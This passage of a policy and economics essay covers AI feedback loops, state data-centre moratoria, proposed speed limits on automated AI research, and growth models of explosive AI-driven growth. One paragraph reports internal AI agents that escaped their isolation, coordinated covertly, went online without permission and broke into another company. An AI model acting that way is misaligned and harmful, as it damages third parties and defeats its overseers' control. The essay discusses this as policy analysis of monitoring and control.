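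The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has more immediate power. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and it reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The companies have to respond to these demands, but the demands don't limit what they can train.

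President Donald Trump's statements on AI have been mixed. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and in October he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements don't restrict any company, but they make a strict federal law less likely while he can veto it.

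| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| New York's moratorium | In force since July | Halts new projects above 50 megawatts |
| Texas's pause | In force since August | Holds up new grid approvals and state permits |
| Local refusals and bans | Many in force, some votes only advisory | Stop particular sites |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Under way | Companies must answer its demands |
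| Pauses promised by governors-elect | Pending | None yet |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Pending | None yet |
| National moratorium on data centres | Proposed | None |
| Speed limits on automated AI research | Proposed | None |

Apart from export controls on chips, the only measures that have stopped anything are those against new buildings. These can weaken the money loop by slowing the growth of compute, but they do little to slow a research loop that runs on chips a laboratory already has.

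### Limits on automated AI research

Outsiders can see a building site, but they usually learn about AI research inside a company only when the company reports it or something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to be taking security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. If the agents had instead discovered a much faster way to train models, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed.

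Chan and colleagues put monitoring first. They suggest that governments consider standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast models are improving. Governments could also place independent auditors inside some AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which measurements to report.

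Their proposed limits go further. A company might have to meet safety conditions before continuing, keep its most capable research systems on isolated networks, or keep gains in ability below a set amount in a given period. Data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down the whole site. Ord briefly lists similar possibilities, including monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels of ability, and bans on some approaches, but does not assess how well they would work.

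Suppose a speed limit allowed a company's best model to gain at most 2 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, or 1.2 a month. The limit would have no effect until progress sped up by about 70%, and would then hold it to 24 points a year however strong the research loop became. But a company could save up new methods and use them all when the limit ended. It could also understate a model's ability unless somebody else tested it.

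No speed limit or compulsory pause of this kind appears to be in force anywhere, and passing a law after an acceleration had begun might take too long. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would lengthen 32-fold during an 18-month legislative process. The best public models would go from completing tasks that take people 27 hours to completing tasks that take them about five months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare these measures in advance. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favoured.

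Governments could slow AI's effects even without limiting research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were met. A developer earns nothing from a hospital that is barred from using its AI system, so such rules would weaken the money loop. But the developer could still use the system in its own laboratory.

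### Alarm that leads to more spending

Fear of AI can also make governments want more of it. Chan and colleagues argue that a country might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. A government that believes this has reason to slow AI everywhere, but even more reason not to slow down alone. Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China follows the same logic. In July 2025 he also issued an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centres, though many towns now want the opposite.

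Europe has responded to falling behind by planning large AI computing centres. In November, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven of these "gigafactories" for about €30 billion. She put the cost of Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The gigafactories would cost about a twentieth of what Moody's expects the six American companies to spend this year, so their direct effect on the world's compute would be small. Spending €500 billion would matter far more, but that figure is an estimate of what Europe needs, not a budget.

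The EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. Because the target is a share, the amount of compute Europe needs rises whenever other countries build more. If the rest of the world doubled its compute from 85 units to 170, Europe would need 30 units instead of 15.

Rivals who copy each other's spending create another feedback loop. Suppose each of two countries raises its spending by $6 for every $10 the other adds. If one adds $10 billion, the other adds $6 billion, the first responds with $3.6 billion, and their combined increase approaches $25 billion. The gain per round trip is 0.36, so the loop amplifies spending without running away. If each country matched every dollar, the gain would be 1 and spending would keep rising.

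Restraint could multiply in the same way, because a country that cuts spending gives its rival less reason to spend. But the rival might see the cut as a chance to take the lead. Which of these happens probably depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to verify agreements. Companies face a similar problem, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't.

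Even a pause can temporarily speed up data centre construction. If a state exempts sites already under construction, a developer who expects a pause in six months has a good reason to start work now. A burst of new construction in Georgia or Ohio before the new governors act would be a sign of this, and would be little help in predicting how many data centres companies would start afterwards.

### Tests due in 2027

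Some of these restraints will soon be tested, because New York's moratorium should end by July 2027 and Texas's legislature meets that year.

| What to watch | Sign of a weak brake | Sign of a strong brake |
|---|---|---|
| Refused projects | Most open elsewhere within a year or so | Most never open |
| State pauses | They end with conditions that companies can easily afford | They continue, and more states adopt them |
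| The lawsuit and the federal investigation | They end in dismissal, fines or promises | An order stops a training run or a release |
| Automated research | AI does more of it and no binding limit follows | A laboratory delays a model because a rule requires it |
| Rival countries | They build more when one country pauses | They accept matching limits that others can check |

Slower building in Texas would not by itself show that politics was responsible, because developers there also have to wait for turbines and transformers. Comparing Texas with states that face the same shortages but have no pause would help. If building fell in states with pauses and rose by a similar amount elsewhere, the projects probably moved. If building fell in states with pauses but stayed on trend elsewhere, the pauses probably reduced the total.

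## Can one loop loosen the brakes on another?

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips may run short of compute for experiments, however many AI researchers it runs. But if its models sell well, it can buy more chips, so the money loop can ease the research loop's shortage of compute. Better AI may also help engineers design better chips, so each dollar of revenue buys more compute. A brake that would stop one loop on its own may therefore be too weak to stop several that feed each other.

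### Adding the loops together

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for growth that keeps speeding up when AI automates part of the work in several fields at once. Their model has two kinds of feedback. Research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Each field contributes the share of its work that AI has automated, divided by a number for how quickly its ideas get harder to find:

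production + software research/1 + hardware research/0.2 + labour's share of income × general research/3.1 > 1

The divisors play the role of β in Jones's equation, so they are roughly the returns to research turned upside down. Hardware's 0.2 corresponds to the r of about 5 for chips, and general research's 3.1 to the r of about 0.3 for the whole American economy. Production has no divisor because building a second machine is no harder than building the first. With labour's share at 0.6, the condition works out as follows:

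| What AI automates | Production | Software | Hardware | General research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% of everything | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 20% of hardware research only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half of software and 10% of hardware research | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Davidson and colleagues give the first three rows as thresholds. With the rounded values used here, the first comes out at just under 14% instead of 13%, a small difference. In the fourth row, neither loop alone would get more than halfway.

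It therefore matters less whether r for software is slightly above or below one. If r were 0.8, full automation of software research would contribute 0.8 of the one needed, and the software loop would die out on its own. But automating just 4% of hardware research would supply the missing 0.2.

Hardware matters so much because its r is high, but the 20% threshold looks suspiciously low. Chip designers have handed much of their work to software for decades without an explosion following. Perhaps those tools don't count as automation in the model's sense, or perhaps the work left to engineers limits progress more than the basic condition allows for.

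### An explosion within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, matched to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere. Growth reaches a singularity, where it becomes infinite, within six years.

That mixture scores about 1.31 under the condition above. Software contributes 1, and one twentieth of hardware research contributes 0.25 of the remaining 0.31. If chips have become much harder to improve than they used to be, so that hardware's divisor is now 1, the total drops to 1.11. Growth would still explode eventually, but with a much smaller margin.

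Six years also leaves time for little more than one generation of new chip factories. Software improves faster than that. In the earlier example with an r of 0.8 and a first doubling of six months, efficiency doubles about three times in the two years a major factory upgrade takes. The software loop could therefore slow considerably before better chips arrived. Ord's proof about minimum round times also rules out a literal singularity, so the six-year figure is better read as a sign of very fast growth than as a date for one.

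The three loops (better software, better chip designs and more chip factories) differ in how much they need from the physical world. Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that the software loop alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. The chance of acceleration from one or more of the loops must be at least as high as the chance from software alone, though an acceleration that needs new factories would give people years of warning.

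### Weak links in production

The main opposing case comes from Christopher Tonetti and Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation describes how ideas get harder to find. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they treat the economy as a chain of tasks in which the scarcest ones limit total output, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at a low 0.3. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

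Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, a third of GDP | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
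| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Infinite free software would make the economy about 1% richer at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, but this makes the strong assumption that nothing else changes. In the second row, half the workforce has nothing to do. If those people moved to the work that machines still couldn't do, they would double the labour there, and output would rise by nearly half instead of a fifth. They may not all be good at their new jobs, so the actual gain is probably somewhere between the two.

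Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, with growing output paying for the research that improves machines. This is a feedback loop, which they call a flywheel, and they ran it at two speeds:

| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
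| Loop strength (threshold 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Outcome | Income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

So weak links delay the explosion in the faster case but don't prevent it. With a loop strength of 2.06, a simplified one-equation version reaches infinity in 23 years, while the full model takes about 40. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

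In the slower case, the paths with full automation and with permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years, so growth figures alone would be almost useless for telling which one the economy was on.

The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people in American business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

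### How fast the human share shrinks

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Jones and Tonetti get an explosion once the last weak links are gone, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation moves through the remaining tasks fast enough. The papers differ in how fast they assume this automation happens.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output per person rises by about 1.4% for every 1% fall in the share of tasks that need people. That share has fallen by about 1.7% a year in American business since 1950, which gives growth of roughly 2.4% a year. If it fell by 4% a year, as it has in the computer industry, growth would be nearly 6%. If it halved every year, output could rise 2.7-fold a year, and weak links would hardly seem to slow growth.

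Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to Jones's fastest scenario on this ground. The post gives the growth rate in that scenario as 13% by 2040, somewhat above the figure in the March version of Jones's paper, and predicts at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

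Anthropic's figures are some evidence for the faster view, at least inside a laboratory. The share of its research and development work that needed more than high-level supervision fell by about a quarter between March and August 2026. At that pace it would halve every year, about 40 times as fast as the human share has fallen in American business. But the figures cover only five months at one company, in work done almost entirely on computers, and the last quarter of the tasks may be much harder than the first.

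It also matters whether AI can automate research before other work. Jones and Tonetti use a single automation process for making goods and for making ideas, so in their model AI can't take over research while people still do most other work. Davidson and colleagues let automation advance at a different rate in each field. That seems more realistic for software research, which needs no electricians or nurses. Weak links elsewhere would then do little to slow the research loop directly, though they could still limit the income available to fund it.

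So far AI has added little to those earnings. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on American productivity is still small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Investors' expectations account for much of what the model attributes to higher output. Yearly figures on the human share of tasks, separately for research and for ordinary production, would show whether the race is going the way Davidson and colleagues assume. If the share fell quickly in research but barely moved in ordinary production, that would suggest a strong software loop in a slowly growing economy.

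### When loops get in each other's way

A displacement spiral would eventually slow the money loop, because people who lose their salaries buy less from AI companies and from the businesses that are those companies' customers. At first, though, layoffs bring AI companies revenue. The firm in Citrini Research's example quadruples its AI budget as it cuts staff. Even if a tenth of a developer's customers went bankrupt, the developer's revenue would rise by 80% if the rest doubled their AI budgets.

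A slump may affect the large cloud companies sooner. Amazon's retail sales and Google's and Meta's advertising depend on consumer spending, and cash from those businesses helps pay for data centres. If a company earns $150 billion in cash and spends all of it on chips and buildings, a 10% fall in cash means it has to borrow $15 billion or cut spending by that amount. If capital spending kept growing while retail sales and advertising fell, the spiral would be a weak brake on the money loop.

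Research also competes with customers for chips. A company that moves a fifth of the chips serving customers to experiments can test more ideas, but it has a fifth less computing to sell. Limits on the revenue loop therefore also limit research, because a company short of cash can't keep giving up those sales.

The AI boom may be slowing automation elsewhere. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of American GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction fell by 22% in a year. Furman explains that extra demand in an economy already at full employment leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which discourages other investment. Tariffs and the end of an earlier factory boom may also have contributed. If robots need new factories, higher interest rates would delay the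 automation of production. That matters for growth because Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth models, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

### If the building stopped

Data-centre construction and equipment now cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports projected spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Furman estimates that the effects of a sudden stop would be much milder than the disaster one would expect.

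Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which the boom never happened. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on the boom was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of that extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American output, so building had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

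| If spending above trend | Effect of building alone on GDP by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Levels off at 1.6% of GDP | 0.45% |
| Keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year | 0.7% |

In the model, if the building and the gains in share prices both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the University of Hawaii. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* reports that Capital Economics, a consultancy, expects suppliers such as Taiwan and Korea to suffer more than the U.S.

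The effect of share prices is less certain. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares gain. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall would cut spending by $81 billion, about a quarter of a percent of GDP. Menzie Chinn, who wrote the post, doesn't expect this to push growth below zero, but he warns that a disorderly fall would make everyone more cautious and concludes "So who knows". *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) examines falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in American share prices and projects substantial cuts in consumption. Furman's figures are a good guide to an orderly end to the boom, but not to a panic in which lenders fail.

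The import share also affects the gain of the displacement spiral. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.15, owners spent or invested an extra 50 for every 100 that workers lost in wages. Suppose 20 of that 50 went into data centres and 15 of the 20 went abroad. American demand would then fall by 45 instead of 30, and the gain would be about 0.23, because profits spent on Taiwanese chips do less to support American jobs. A halt in building would raise the gain only a little further, to 0.25, since just 5 of the 20 was being spent in America.

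The effect of a halt on research and layoffs would depend on its cause. If lenders pulled back while customers still wanted more AI, compute would stay scarce. Laboratories would have fewer chips for experiments, AI would cost more relative to wages, and both loops would slow. If customers lost interest instead, idle chips would be cheap to rent. A laboratory with cash could then run more experiments than before, and a firm that still wanted to replace staff could do it for less. The rental price of AI chips in the months after a halt would be the quickest way to tell which cause was at work.
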